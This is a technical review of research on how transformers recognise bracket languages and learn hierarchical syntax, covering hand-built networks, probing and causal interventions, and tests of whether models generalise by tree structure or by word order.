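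Each round uses one layer, so every extra level of nesting needs another layer. For strings up to ten levels deep, this network needs 11 layers and the counting network needs two. The length of the string doesn't change the number of layers needed, since one round matches all the pairs in `()()()` at once.

In this form, the method needs attention in both directions, as in BERT, because an opening bracket has to be matched with a closing bracket that comes later. It resembles a bottom-up parser that completes the smallest phrases first. Even if the counting and matching networks accepted the same strings, a probe could recover depth after the first layer of the counting network. In the matching network, it would find completed pairs, with the innermost appearing in the earliest layers.

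### Limits on long and deep strings

In 2020, Michael Hahn proved that self-attention of fixed size has trouble with brackets as strings grow without limit. For example, a network with hard attention, in which each head copies from exactly one position, cannot recognise balanced strings of unlimited depth, even with only one type of bracket.

Another result covers ordinary soft attention, which averages over positions. As Yang and colleagues summarise it, changing one symbol in a string of length n can change an output by at most a constant divided by n. A single wrong bracket makes a balanced string unbalanced, so with 1,000 brackets, the outputs for a balanced string and an unbalanced one may differ by only a thousandth. The network might still classify both correctly, but its confidence would have to shrink as strings got longer.

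The result for soft attention assumes that position encodings stay within fixed bounds and that the operations at each position can magnify a small difference only up to a fixed limit. Layer normalisation can break the second assumption because it can rescale a tiny difference to full size.

The two constructions avoid Hahn's limits for different reasons. Neighbour matching uses hard attention and depends on bounded depth. If strings never nest more than m levels deep, m rounds are enough at any length. The counting network avoids the limits by using layer normalisation to recover the depth from an average that shrinks as the string grows. In theory it can handle unlimited depth if given extra information such as the string's length, but Yao, Peng and colleagues caution that training may not find this solution.

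Both networks need more numerical precision as the input gets longer, because they must tell its positions apart. This takes about 10 bits for 1,000 symbols and 20 for a million. Yao, Peng and colleagues proved that their hard-attention networks need this growing precision even at depth two. But the requirement depends on how attention breaks ties. A causal version that always picks the rightmost of the positions tied for the highest score can recognise brackets of bounded depth without any position encoding.

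### What training finds

Yao, Peng and colleagues also trained transformers on Dyck-(8,10) strings of up to 700 symbols, then measured how often the models predicted the right closing bracket. All the models with at least two layers were almost perfect at the training lengths. On strings of 701 to 1,400 symbols, only models that encoded position as a single steadily increasing number stayed almost perfect. Models with the two usual encodings, learned vectors and sine waves, did much worse.

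This encoding did not help with ordinary text. A RoBERTa model that used it reached a slightly worse loss on Wikipedia articles (1.55) than one with learned vectors (1.31).

Trained networks sometimes resemble the counting construction. In *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020) found that the second layer of a trained model attends to the correct earlier bracket, and they suggest that the start marker can represent an empty stack. Yao, Peng and colleagues note that this pattern becomes less regular in more deeply nested strings, and they suggest that a code for depth that extends to any number of levels is hard to learn.

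In October 2026, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson ran a broader test in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*. They checked seven theories of what transformers can do against the results of training. Six of the theories apply to brackets. Each replaces the transformer with a simpler model of computation, such as a circuit or a program that can only count earlier symbols, and classifies a task as easy if that model can do it.

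After each bracket, the transformers had to list every symbol that could come next, and a string counted as correct only if all the lists were right. In one experiment, the researchers trained and tested each four-layer model on strings of one length, with lengths ranging from 8 to 256 pairs of brackets. A length counted as solved if at least one of five training runs got 90% of the test strings right with some amount of training data. In a second experiment, they trained models on strings of up to 32 pairs and tested them on strings of up to 256, trying 27 combinations of model size and position encoding.

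| Language | Theories predicting "easy" | Solved when trained on the same length | Solved up to 256 pairs after training on up to 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One type, depth at most 4 | 6 of 6 | up to 256 pairs | no |
| Two types, depth at most 4 | 6 of 6 | up to 256 pairs | no |
| One type, unlimited depth | 3 of 6 | up to 64 pairs | yes, in one combination |
| Two types, unlimited depth | 2 of 6 | up to 64 pairs | no |

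Brackets nested to a bounded depth were easier to match, as the theories predicted, but only in strings of the length used in training. Classifying a task as easy in theory means at most that some set of weights solves it. Across all their tasks, Altabaa and colleagues found that predictions of difficulty were much more reliable than predictions of ease.

For the unlimited languages, the researchers drew strings at random from all balanced strings of a given length, so longer strings tended to be more deeply nested. By a standard estimate, the average maximum depth is about 13 for 64 pairs of brackets and 27 for 256. The models may therefore have failed beyond 64 pairs because of the extra nesting, the extra length or both.

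The success with one bracket type came from a single run of a model without position encodings, apart from a marker at the start of the string. Altabaa and colleagues connect it to the theory that a simple counting program can solve this language at any length. Because counting is enough for one bracket type but not for two, this success is not evidence of anything like a stack.

The later test was much harder than the one by Yao, Peng and colleagues, so its poor results on longer strings may not conflict with theirs. Its strings were up to eight times the longest training length, compared with twice in the earlier test, and it did not include the encoding that had worked so well there. It also counted a string as correct only if every answer in it was correct. If errors were independent, a model that is right 99.9% of the time at each step would get only about 60% of 256-pair strings completely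 right.

Altabaa and colleagues also gave the task to five pretrained language models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning switched off. None solved any of the bracket languages at 128 pairs. GPT-5 also had trouble with reasoning switched on, which the researchers think was probably because the answer format required a list for every position in the string. These results are weak evidence about how well such models track nesting in ordinary text or code, and they don't cover later models.

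### Grammars without visible brackets

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained GPT-2-style models on strings from richer context-free grammars, which are closer to natural language. These strings contain no brackets, so the models had to infer the constituents from sequences of ambiguous symbols. Allen-Zhu and Li found that the models' activations encode where constituents end and which categories they belong to.

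The attention patterns resembled dynamic programming, a method that parses short stretches of a string, stores the results and combines them to parse longer stretches. For example, such a parser can recognise "the keys to the cabinet" as a noun phrase by combining its stored results for "the keys" and "to the cabinet". To do this, it needs the position where the earlier constituent ended. In the trained models, attention from the end of one constituent often went to the end of a neighbouring one, which would supply that position.

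The experiment shows that next-word training can produce an encoding of constituents when the text does not mark them. However, every string came from a context-free grammar, so learning that grammar was the best way to predict the next symbol. English text contains many other clues to the next word. Attention that resembles a parser's steps is also not enough to show that the predictions depend on those steps. Showing that would require an intervention.

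### What counts as stack-like

If "stack-like" only means giving the same answers as a stack, a network can easily meet the standard in small bracket languages. In Dyck-(2,3), the stack has only 15 possible states (1 + 2 + 4 + 8), so a network could memorise what may follow each one without representing nesting. Dyck-(8,10) has about 1.2 billion possible stacks, so success there is much better evidence of a general method.

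A stricter definition requires the model to store the same contents as a stack. The counting network stores only part of them. After `([{}`, its final vector contains the depth, 2, and the stack top, `[`. The `(` underneath is not in that vector, so a probe could not recover the whole stack from it, though the `(` is still available to the model at the first position.

The strictest definition requires the same operations, adding and removing one item at a time, which the counting network lacks. Editing the stored depth would reveal the difference. If a researcher changed it from 2 to 1 after `([{}`, the second layer's head would select `(`, and the network would allow `)` instead of `]`. The error would disappear at the next symbol, because the network counts all the brackets again from the input. In a program with a stack, removing an item would affect every later step.

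Editing the depth represented in the network changes its output exactly as the new depth predicts, so the network causally uses a representation of nesting even though it has no stack. A trained bracket model could therefore fail a test for the full stack and still use nested structure to predict every closing bracket, so probes and ablations need to test for depth and the stack top separately from the full stack.

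## Whether trained bracket models use the stack that can be read from them

Depth and the stack top affect the output of a hand-built network because its designer chose the weights that way. In a trained network, researchers have to find these quantities and then test whether the predictions depend on them. Bracket models suit such tests because they are small enough for researchers to intervene on every attention step.

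### Stack-like attention and decodable depth

In *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang measured how closely attention follows a stack. They called a model compatible with a stack if, at every closing bracket that left something on the stack, at least one second-layer head gave its highest attention weight to the bracket now on top of the stack.

They compared two models that differed only in whether each string began with a start marker. On strings with two bracket types and lengths seen in training, the model with the marker was fully compatible and the model without it almost never was. The model without the marker was still close to perfect on those strings, so it did not need stack-like attention to solve them. On longer strings, the model with the marker was more accurate. After training on up to 50 symbols, it got 93% of strings of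 76 to 100 symbols right, while the model without it got 15%. The marker may have helped in some other way, so this comparison does not show that the attention pattern caused the higher accuracy.

*Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn, 2025) looked for stacks in the activations of one-layer transformers. The models were trained on strings with one bracket type and on Shuffle-k languages, which interleave k balanced strings, each with its own bracket type. For example, `([)]` is valid in Shuffle-2 because `()` and `[]` are balanced separately. One counter is enough for each bracket type, so the task requires only k counters, each giving the depth of a separate stack. The model doesn't need to record which type of bracket opened last.

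Linear probes predicted these depths accurately from the final layer, while probes trained on randomised depths did about as well as guessing. To check the method, Tiwari and colleagues compiled a known program for one bracket type into transformer weights, and their probes recovered the depth there too. They do not claim that the trained models use the depths.

Being able to decode the depth from a model also doesn't imply that the model stores what is on the stack. *Refit the Probe* describes four-layer transformers trained on the same strings of two bracket types, some to predict the depth and others to predict the type of bracket on top of the stack. The test for the top bracket used only positions where bracket counts and the last few symbols didn't help predict its type. At the third layer, a probe identified the type with 96% accuracy in the models trained to predict it, but with only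 54% accuracy in those trained to predict exact depth, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### Many attention patterns solve the same task

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that a model can also match brackets perfectly with attention that looks nothing like a stack. They considered two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket, and asked what conditions the second layer's attention must satisfy for the model to predict strings of any length as well as possible.

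The balance condition is that the two brackets of a matched pair such as `()` must make contributions to the attention output that cancel, because the pair has no effect on which closing bracket is due later. Otherwise, a long run of matched pairs would outweigh the contribution of the bracket that is still open. An opening bracket can therefore have a higher or lower attention score than its partner, but the difference must be the same for every closing bracket that attends to the pair.

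Uniform attention, which gives every symbol the same weight, meets this condition. Suppose each opening bracket contributes a vector that depends on its type and depth, and its partner contributes the same vector with a minus sign. After `([{}`, the contributions add up to

(round, depth 1) + (square, depth 2) + (curly, depth 3) − (curly, depth 3) = (round, depth 1) + (square, depth 2)

The sum contains the whole stack, and the MLP can use the deeper of the two remaining brackets to allow `]`. This network's attention map is uniform, but its activations contain more of the stack than those of a network that retrieves only the stack top. Wen and colleagues fixed the attention to be uniform and trained the rest of the model, which reached more than 99% accuracy.

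Ordinary training also produces varied attention patterns. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer, one-head models on Dyck-(2,4) from 40 random starting points. All predicted at least 97% of closing brackets correctly on strings like those in training. To compare two attention maps, they summed the squared differences between corresponding weights. On one 16-symbol string, the average difference between models was 2.20 with position encodings and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 between random maps. The average fell to 0.24 when they fixed the first layer to supply only type and depth, so much of the variety seems to come from what the first layer learns.

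A model without a stack-like attention map may therefore still track nesting perfectly, so the lack of such a map doesn't show that the model fails to track it. A stack-like map is better evidence, but it doesn't show that the prediction depends on what the head copies. Wen and colleagues similarly prove that two transformers can share any single weight matrix and still compute different functions. They don't extend their criticism to studies that trace a whole circuit through one model.

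### Blocking attention to the stack top

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, intervened on both the attention and the decoded quantities. Their models have two layers with one head each, so there are only two attention maps. The base models learned Dyck-(20,10) from 10,000 strings, and four harder variants had up to 40 bracket types or a maximum depth of up to 18. The main measure, long-distance accuracy, is the accuracy on closing brackets that come at least ten places after their matching opening brackets.

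When a closing bracket is due, the second layer's head in the harder variants puts at least 98% of its attention on the stack top, compared with less than 2% if it attended equally to every position. Sharma and colleagues blocked this connection by setting its score to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. The table shows long-distance accuracy before and after blocking, along with the accuracy of a random guess among the bracket types. The second column gives R² for a linear probe of depth, which is the share of the variation in depth that the probe explains.

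| Language | Depth probe R² | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after blocking (%) | Random guess (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-(20,18) | 0.89 | 100.0 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Dyck-(30,14) | 0.85 | 99.8 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Dyck-(40,10) | 0.71 | 99.9 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Dyck-(40,18) | 0.72 | 99.9 | 2.7 | 2.5 |

Blocking this connection lowered accuracy by an average of 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, while blocking a random connection lowered it by 0.014. The models were left guessing, so no other route supplied the bracket type. However, when the blocked connection has 98% of the weight, the head scales up the remaining 2% about fiftyfold. Its output is then unlike anything it normally produces, which could itself cause errors.

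Activation patching avoids this problem. Sharma and colleagues changed the type of an opening bracket and kept the strings where the model then predicted the wrong closing bracket. They restored the original vector at the position of that prediction, at one stage of the network at a time. Restoring it before the second layer's attention recovered none of the original prediction, and restoring it afterwards recovered all of it. They point out that the full recovery is guaranteed, because nothing from other positions can reach this one after the last attention step. But the failure to recover the prediction before that step shows that the bracket type reaches this position through the second layer's attention.

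### Removing the decoded depth and distance

Sharma and colleagues also removed the directions that their probes used for depth and for distance in the tree of brackets. If P is the projection onto those directions, the edit to a vector h is

h′ = h − Ph

Removing depth did not change long-distance accuracy in the harder variants. For distance, the researchers removed between 2 and 64 directions from the base model's 64-dimensional vectors and compared the loss with the loss from removing random directions.

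| Directions removed | Loss of accuracy, distance probe | Loss of accuracy, random |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.301 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |
| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

Removing all 64 dimensions deletes the entire vector in both cases, which makes that comparison uninformative. Sharma and colleagues conclude that attention to the top of the stack is causally necessary, but that depth and distance are not, even though they can be decoded.

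The distance probe probably decoded little. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.35 with the true distances, and its R² was −0.17, so always guessing the average distance would have given smaller errors. Part of the problem may be that the probe fits plain distance, which usually cannot match a tree exactly. Removing the directions found by such a weak probe may leave most of the information about distance in place.

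The depth probe is much better, so the result for depth needs another explanation. The most likely one is that the directions were removed after the second layer's head had retrieved the stack top. At that point, choosing the closing bracket requires only the type of the retrieved bracket. Sharma and colleagues do not state exactly where in the network they removed the directions, but they fitted the probes to the output of the final block and describe the random directions used for comparison as coming from the same layer.

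The hand-built counting network of Yao, Peng and colleagues would give the same result, even though it uses depth to find the stack top. After `([{}`, the network still chooses `]` if the depth is deleted once the head has retrieved `[`. Deleting the depth before the retrieval would leave the attention scores with only the terms for position and opening brackets. These add up to 2.2 for `(`, 2.3 for `[`, 2.5 for `{` and 0.7 for `}`, so the head would retrieve `{` and the network would wrongly choose `}`.

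An appendix experiment comes closer to testing the trained models before retrieval. Sharma and colleagues projected the probe's directions into the second layer's queries and keys, removed them there and recalculated the attention. The attention weight on the top of the stack started close to 1 and fell by 0.78 with 8 dimensions removed, 0.82 with 16 and 0.89 with 32. Removing the directions from only the queries or only the keys also had a large effect. Sharma and colleagues accept that the attention mechanism probably uses the decodable geometry, which considerably weakens their claim that the geometry plays no causal part.

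This experiment does not clearly show that the models use depth or distance either. Sharma and colleagues report no comparison with removing random directions from the queries and keys, and removing eight random directions from the residual stream was already very damaging. The probe learned its directions from the final layer's output, and those directions may represent something different at the input to the second layer's attention. The experiment presumably tested the weak distance probe, because it removed up to 32 dimensions and a linear depth probe has only one direction.

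### What "idle" depends on

The effect of an intervention depends on where it is made and what the model has to output. In *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Singh (2026) removed a depth direction from the final vectors of one-layer models like those of Tiwari and colleagues. The share of strings that the models got completely right fell almost to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. This looks like the opposite of Sharma and colleagues' result, although both experiments appear to have edited the end of the network.

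In Shuffle-6, `)` is allowed whenever a round bracket is open, so the output layer needs some information about depth. In Dyck-(20,10), it needs the type of the bracket on top of the stack to choose a closing bracket. Depth still determines whether the string can end or has to close a bracket, but long-distance accuracy hardly tests this. Singh re-ran only the output layer after the edit. The experiment therefore shows that this layer reads the depth direction, but it doesn't show whether the attention or the MLP uses depth to compute anything.

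The collapse does not show that the models lack another encoding of depth that could make up for the loss, though Singh also takes it as a sign that they do. In *Refit the Probe*, removing the probe's direction from four-layer transformers trained to output the depth lowered accuracy by nearly a third, yet a new probe trained on the edited activations still recovered the depth perfectly. These transformers had relied on one encoding while another remained. BERT-base also stores a word's depth in the tree more than once.

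Removing 32 directions one after another, with a new probe each time, eliminated 83% of these models' accuracy above chance, while removing 32 random directions eliminated 4%. This is much better evidence that the models depend on decodable depth. However, they were trained to output the depth, so they could hardly have avoided using it, unlike a model that only has to predict the next bracket.

The layer also affected the result in larger models. *Refit the Probe* reports the same kind of edit on a version of Pythia-410M further trained to output bracket depth. The probe was most accurate near the end of the network, at layer 22 (counting from 0), but removing its direction there eliminated only about 4% of the model's above-chance accuracy. The largest average loss was 21%, at layer 9, though the loss at that layer varied greatly between training runs.

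A more decisive experiment on the models of Sharma and colleagues would replace the depth with a different value before the second layer's attention, instead of removing it. If the models use depth as the counting network does, they should retrieve the open bracket at the new depth and predict the bracket that closes it. General damage to the activations would be unlikely to cause that particular error. The evidence so far is that these models need the connection to the stack top, but how they find the stack top is still unknown.

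The right place to intervene also differs between training runs. One of the additional runs reached similar accuracy with the specialised attention in its first layer. If blocking the usual second-layer connection in that model had only a small effect, this would not show that the model did not retrieve the stack top.

### A small agreement model

Sharma and colleagues trained models with the same two-layer, one-head design on a simplified form of subject-verb agreement. Each sentence had one subject, up to three prepositional phrases whose nouns were singular or plural at random, and a special verb token at the end. The model had to choose a singular or plural verb to match the subject. Across four training runs, accuracy was 99.2% to 99.4% however many prepositional phrases there were.

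In three of the runs, blocking the second layer's attention from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance. In the fourth, some information about the subject's number also passed through the first layer, and accuracy collapsed only when the researchers blocked the connection in both layers. Patching again showed that the retrieval happens in the second layer's attention. This resembles Pythia-1b, where a single head carries most of the subject's number, but the model here was trained only on sentences from one template.

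The pilot does not replicate the other half of the bracket result. Sharma and colleagues describe it as showing that hierarchical variables are decodable but unnecessary, but they probed only two variables, the subject's number and the number of attractors. The subject's number is the answer the model must give, so it can hardly be unnecessary. The number of attractors is irrelevant to the verb, and a probe for it failed badly on sentences unlike those it was trained on (R² = −12.3). Neither variable describes how the words form phrases, and Sharma and colleagues report no results from removing either from the activations.

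Sharma and colleagues also argue that equal accuracy with zero to three attractors rules out a shortcut based on position. It does rule out copying the number of the nearest noun, which would fail more often with attractors present. But their description of the template suggests that the subject always comes first, and if so, copying the number of the first noun would work equally well for every sentence. A model could do this through a single attention connection to the subject, and blocking that connection would do as much damage as in a model that had parsed the sentence.

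## Testing whether a model generalizes by tree structure or by word order

Nearly all the yes/no questions that children hear fit both a rule about sentence structure and a simpler rule about word order, yet children reliably prefer the structural rule. Noam Chomsky argued from this that people have an innate bias towards structural rules. Researchers have since turned his argument into an experiment on neural networks. They train a model only on examples that fit both a hierarchical rule, based on the parse tree, and a linear rule, based on word order. They then test it on sentences where the two rules give different answers.

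### Question formation and tense reinflection

*Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020) sets out the two tasks that most later studies use. In question formation, the model turns a statement into a yes/no question. The hierarchical rule moves the main clause's auxiliary (a helping verb such as "do") to the front, while the linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. In tense reinflection, the model changes a past-tense sentence to the present, so it must choose a singular or plural verb. The hierarchical rule makes the verb agree with its subject, while the linear rule makes it agree with the most recent noun.

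| Task and stage | Input | Hierarchical rule | Linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question, training | The newts do see my yak who does fly. | Do the newts see my yak who does fly? | Same |
| Question, test | The newts who don't fly do see my yak. | Do the newts who don't fly see my yak? | Don't the newts who fly do see my yak? |
| Tense, training | My yak swam. | My yak swims. | Same |
| Tense, test | My zebra by the yaks swam. | My zebra by the yaks swims. | My zebra by the yaks swim. |

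The training data also includes sentences with the same construction as the test items, but the model is trained only to copy these sentences, never to transform them.

Full-sentence accuracy requires every word of the answer to be right, while first-word accuracy checks only the auxiliary at the start of the question. "Do the newts who don't fly do see my yak?" begins correctly but leaves in a second "do", so it counts as correct only for first-word accuracy. McCoy, Frank and Linzen relied on the first word because their models often cut sentences short or confused similar words. They left out test sentences with two identical auxiliaries. They also left out those with one singular and one plural auxiliary, because a model could get these right from grammatical number alone. Most of their models began with one of the two auxiliaries more than 98% of the time, so low first-word accuracy means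 the model followed the linear rule. For tense reinflection, the equivalent measure is the share of main verbs with the right form.

These first experiments used recurrent networks, with 100 training runs for each design. On question formation, the median first-word accuracy of the designs that had learned the task ranged from 1% to 78%, depending on details with no obvious connection to grammar. On tense reinflection, none of the same designs exceeded 4%, so the good scores on questions did not come from a general bias towards hierarchy. Only a network that processed each sentence along its correct parse tree followed the hierarchical rule in both tasks, scoring 99% and 94%. When the trees instead branched to the right at every word, it scored 5% and 7%.

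### Transformers trained from scratch

Petty and Frank (2021), in *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, gave the same tasks to three-layer transformers. The models perfectly transformed at least 95% of sentences of familiar kinds. On the test questions, their median first-word accuracy was 0.03%, compared with 32.9% for one of the recurrent designs. They also followed the linear rule in tense reinflection.

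Two further tasks gave similar results. In the first, the models had to negate sentences, but the training data included no examples of negating a sentence that opened with a subordinate clause. Given "Because the cat will swim the bird will sing", they put "not" after the first "will", which negated the wrong clause. In the second, the models had to write out the meaning of sentences such as "The boy by the king sees himself". The transformers overwhelmingly took "himself" to be the king, the nearest noun, whereas one recurrent design had a median of 65.8% correct.

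Petty and Frank conclude that transformers do well on grammar benchmarks mainly because of their huge training sets, not because the architecture favours syntax. All ten of their runs on question formation failed to generalize by tree structure, with nearly identical results. Ten failures would be unlikely if more than about a quarter of such runs generally succeeded, so the preference for word order is well established for these settings. But the settings were narrow, with small models and training that stopped early.

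### Pretraining on ordinary text

In *Coloring the Blank Slate*, Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022) further trained models that had already learned from large amounts of text, using the ambiguous examples. They used passives as well as question formation. When "Her walruses above my unicorns annoyed her quail" is made passive, the hierarchical rule moves the object, "her quail", to the front, while the linear rule moves the second noun phrase, "my unicorns". The table shows the percentage of test sentences in which the models moved the right auxiliary or noun.

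| Model | Questions, English | Questions, German | Passives, English | Passives, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer from scratch | 7 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| T5 | 87 | – | 100 | – |
| mT5 (multilingual) | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| BART | 96 | – | 100 | – |
| mBART (multilingual) | 59 | 82 | 80 | 98 |

The pretrained models have 12 layers and the transformer trained from scratch has one, so depth could have explained their different results. To test this, Mueller and colleagues reset the pretrained models' weights to random values and trained them for up to 500 epochs. Their accuracy never exceeded 50% on either task. The difference therefore came from pretraining rather than depth, though the reset models did not follow the linear rule consistently either.

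The pretraining text may have contained direct examples of the hierarchical rule. Mueller and colleagues searched 118.3 million English sentences from mT5's training corpus for statements next to their matching questions, with two auxiliaries in each. They found 13 such pairs, all of which also fit the linear rule. By their estimate, mT5 saw only about two pairs during all of its training that could have distinguished the rules. This definition of evidence is narrow, because a question can be informative without its statement. "Has my unicorn that hasn't amused the yaks eaten?" shows by itself that the auxiliary at the front can belong to a verb beyond the relative clause. The researchers accept that the pretrained models had probably seen the structures in the test. The experiment shows that a model can learn the hierarchical pattern from plain text, though possibly from direct examples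 of it.

After training to turn English active sentences into passives and to copy German sentences, mT5 moved the right noun phrase when making German sentences passive. But it followed the English steps, inserting "was" and "by" and leaving the German case endings unchanged. It seems to find the phrase to move and apply a learned list of steps, instead of converting the meaning of an active sentence into a passive one.

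### Speech to children

The pretrained models' training data contained far more words than any child hears. *How poor is the stimulus?* (Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues, 2023) trained four-layer transformers on 8.5 million words of speech addressed to children, somewhat less than American children hear by the age of three. The models then chose among six questions based on "The dog who has seen a boy did try". The table gives the average over ten runs for sentences of this type.

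| Question | Auxiliary at the front | Auxiliary removed from its place | Preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the dog who has seen a boy try? | first | main | 31 |
| Has the dog who has seen a boy did try? | first | none | 25 |
| Did the dog who has seen a boy did try? | main | none | 21 |
| Did the dog who seen a boy did try? | main | first | 16 |
| Did the dog who has seen a boy try? | main | main | 6 |
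| Has the dog who seen a boy did try? | first | first | 1 |

The correct question was the second least common choice, well below the 17% expected from guessing. Yedetore and colleagues note that over 70% of the choices depended at least partly on linear order. But the purely linear question, in the last row, was the least common choice, probably because "who seen" is an unlikely sequence of words. These results suggest that the model avoids unlikely local sequences more than it follows either rule.

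A second experiment trained the models to turn statements into questions, using 10,870 real examples. On ordinary questions, they chose the right first word almost every time. When the linear and hierarchical rules gave different answers, the models followed the linear rule more often. Training the transformers first to predict the next word in the children's corpus made them follow the hierarchical rule less often. With some pairs of auxiliaries, the models usually put the same word at the front wherever it stood in the statement. A test that allows for only two rules would miss this word-specific behavior.

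Yedetore and colleagues conclude that a model trained only on text needs stronger biases than transformers have to learn English questions as children do. They acknowledge that children also have intonation, visual information and meaning to learn from.

### Hierarchical behaviour late in training

Researchers who stop training a model when it stops improving on familiar sentences can miss what it would learn later. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained transformers with 2 to 10 layers for 300,000 steps on the same two tasks, with ten runs at each depth. Accuracy on familiar sentences levelled off early, and earlier studies had stopped training there. At that point, the models of the best depth averaged below 40% on the test questions and below 50% on the test verbs. With further training, mean accuracy reached about 80%,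 and several runs were almost perfect. The researchers call this delayed improvement structural grokking.

Most runs at intermediate depths eventually passed 80%, but very shallow and very deep models rarely or never did. Murty and colleagues therefore attribute the earlier failures to stopping training too soon and to using models that were too shallow or too deep. Stopping too soon does not easily explain why Mueller and colleagues' reset models failed, because 500 epochs on their data is about 390,000 steps. Those models had 12 layers, so depth remains a possible reason.

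The training objectives also differed. Petty and Frank's models learned to map an input to an output, while those of Murty and colleagues learned to predict every next word, including the words of the input sentence. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) compares training objectives on five tasks, including question formation. It reports that models trained on next-word prediction generalized by tree structure, while those trained only to produce the output often did not.

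Predicting the input could help because the input contains hierarchical patterns. Even in a statement, a model has to link the auxiliary to "walrus" to predict "does" rather than "do" after "My walrus by the yaks". McCoy, Frank and Linzen saw a similar effect in a recurrent network. Its accuracy on ambiguous tense reinflection rose from 4% to 99% when it also learned unambiguous question formation and the sentences in both tasks had auxiliaries. They suspected that the gain came from copied sentences such as "My zebras by the yak do read", which show a verb agreeing with its subject across an intervening noun. The network may have learned agreement from these sentences instead of extending a hierarchical rule from one task to the other. Hierarchical generalization from "ambiguous" data may therefore depend heavily on unambiguous evidence elsewhere in the training set.

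### The same training can produce either rule

In *Sometimes I am a tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) linked the rule a model learns to the sentences it trains on. Models are more likely to learn the hierarchical rule from sentences with a relative clause in the middle, such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", and the linear rule from sentences with one at the end, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait". Qin et al. also found that runs of the same model fall into separate groups.

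*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation with 80 runs for each mixture of the two types. The question examples always fit both rules. Average first-word accuracy jumped from almost zero to about 80% when sentences that favour the hierarchical rule made up 10% of the mixture, but individual runs ended either near 0% or between 80% and 100%. Even when all the sentences favoured the hierarchical rule, some runs learned the linear one.

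Larger models gave more extreme results. When 90% of the sentences favoured the hierarchical rule, three-layer models clustered around 70%, and few reached 100%. Most six-layer models reached 100%, but some scored 0%. Zhao and colleagues infer that the smaller models lacked the capacity to follow either rule consistently, and that chance factors in training, such as the initial weights, determined which rule the larger models followed.

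An average accuracy of 80% may not match the accuracy of any single model, since eight perfect runs and two complete failures also average 80%. A paper that claims an architecture "generalizes hierarchically" should report the share of training runs that do so.

A single trained model may also contain both rules. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* pruned trained models, removing some of their connections, and found subnetworks that followed the hierarchical rule alongside others that followed linear order. A model's answers show which rule prevails on the sentences tested, but the model may contain another rule that determines its answers on other inputs.

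### Measuring how tree-like a computation is

Murty, Sharma, Andreas and Manning had proposed a way to look for trees in the computation itself in 2022, in *Characterizing intrinsic compositionality in transformers with tree projections*. In a network that strictly follows a tree, the vector for a phrase depends only on the words inside that phrase. Their measure asks how close a transformer comes to this:

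1. Take a stretch of words and record the vectors the model gives it in the full sentence.
2. Compute the vectors again while blocking attention to all words outside the stretch, and measure the change.
3. Add up the changes for all the phrases in a possible binary tree. The tree with the smallest total fits the computation best.
4. Compare that total with the average for random trees. The larger the gap, the more tree-like the computation.

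The sentence "my yak swims" has two possible binary trees, one grouping "my yak" and the other "yak swims". If, in a bidirectional model, isolating "my yak" changes its vectors by 0.1 and isolating "yak swims" changes its vectors by 0.5, the tree with "my yak" fits better. The score is the average change over both trees minus the change for the better tree, which is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. If both changes were 0.3, the score would be zero because neither grouping would stand out. Unlike a structural probe, the method needs no annotated parses, and it recovers phrases instead of links between words.

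In 2023, Murty and colleagues applied the measure to 10,000 training sentences at regular intervals during training. In both tasks, the computation was most tree-like in models of the depth that generalized best. The size of the weights and the concentration of attention did not predict which depth this was. The published comparison covers only three depths for each task, so it suggests but does not establish that tree-like computation causes hierarchical generalization.

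The recovered trees also moved closer to the correct parses in every model, including those that never learned the hierarchical rule. A transformer can therefore build its vectors roughly according to the correct phrases and still put the wrong auxiliary at the front. The measurements used training sentences, so the failing models may have grouped the test sentences wrongly. If they did not, they had roughly the right structure but did not use it to choose the auxiliary.

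### Predicting the rule from attention

If models with the same training follow different rules, it might be possible to predict each model's rule from its internal workings before testing it. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tried this with 270 small transformers that classified strings of one bracket type as valid or invalid. One possible rule required equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other required correct nesting. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither. They then tested the models on strings such as `())(`, which have equal numbers but are not correctly nested.

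Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that distinguished positions where the closing brackets so far outnumbered the opening ones from all other positions. Among models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a head that did this on familiar strings rejected most of the badly nested test strings. About a third of the models that rejected most of these strings had no such head. Depth, width and the strength of regularization were better predictors of the rule a model learned than the heads were, except for combinations of settings absent from the data used to fit the predictions. For those combinations, the heads still predicted the rule moderately well, while the settings did little better than chance.

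When the researchers ablated the attention patterns by making all attention uniform, the effect depended on the type of head a model had. Models with heads that consistently attended to the excess closing brackets became worse at rejecting badly nested strings, as one would expect. Models with heads that attended to those brackets only when the final position also had an excess became better at it. This second type of head was a sign that a model followed the nesting rule, although its attention pattern interfered with doing so.

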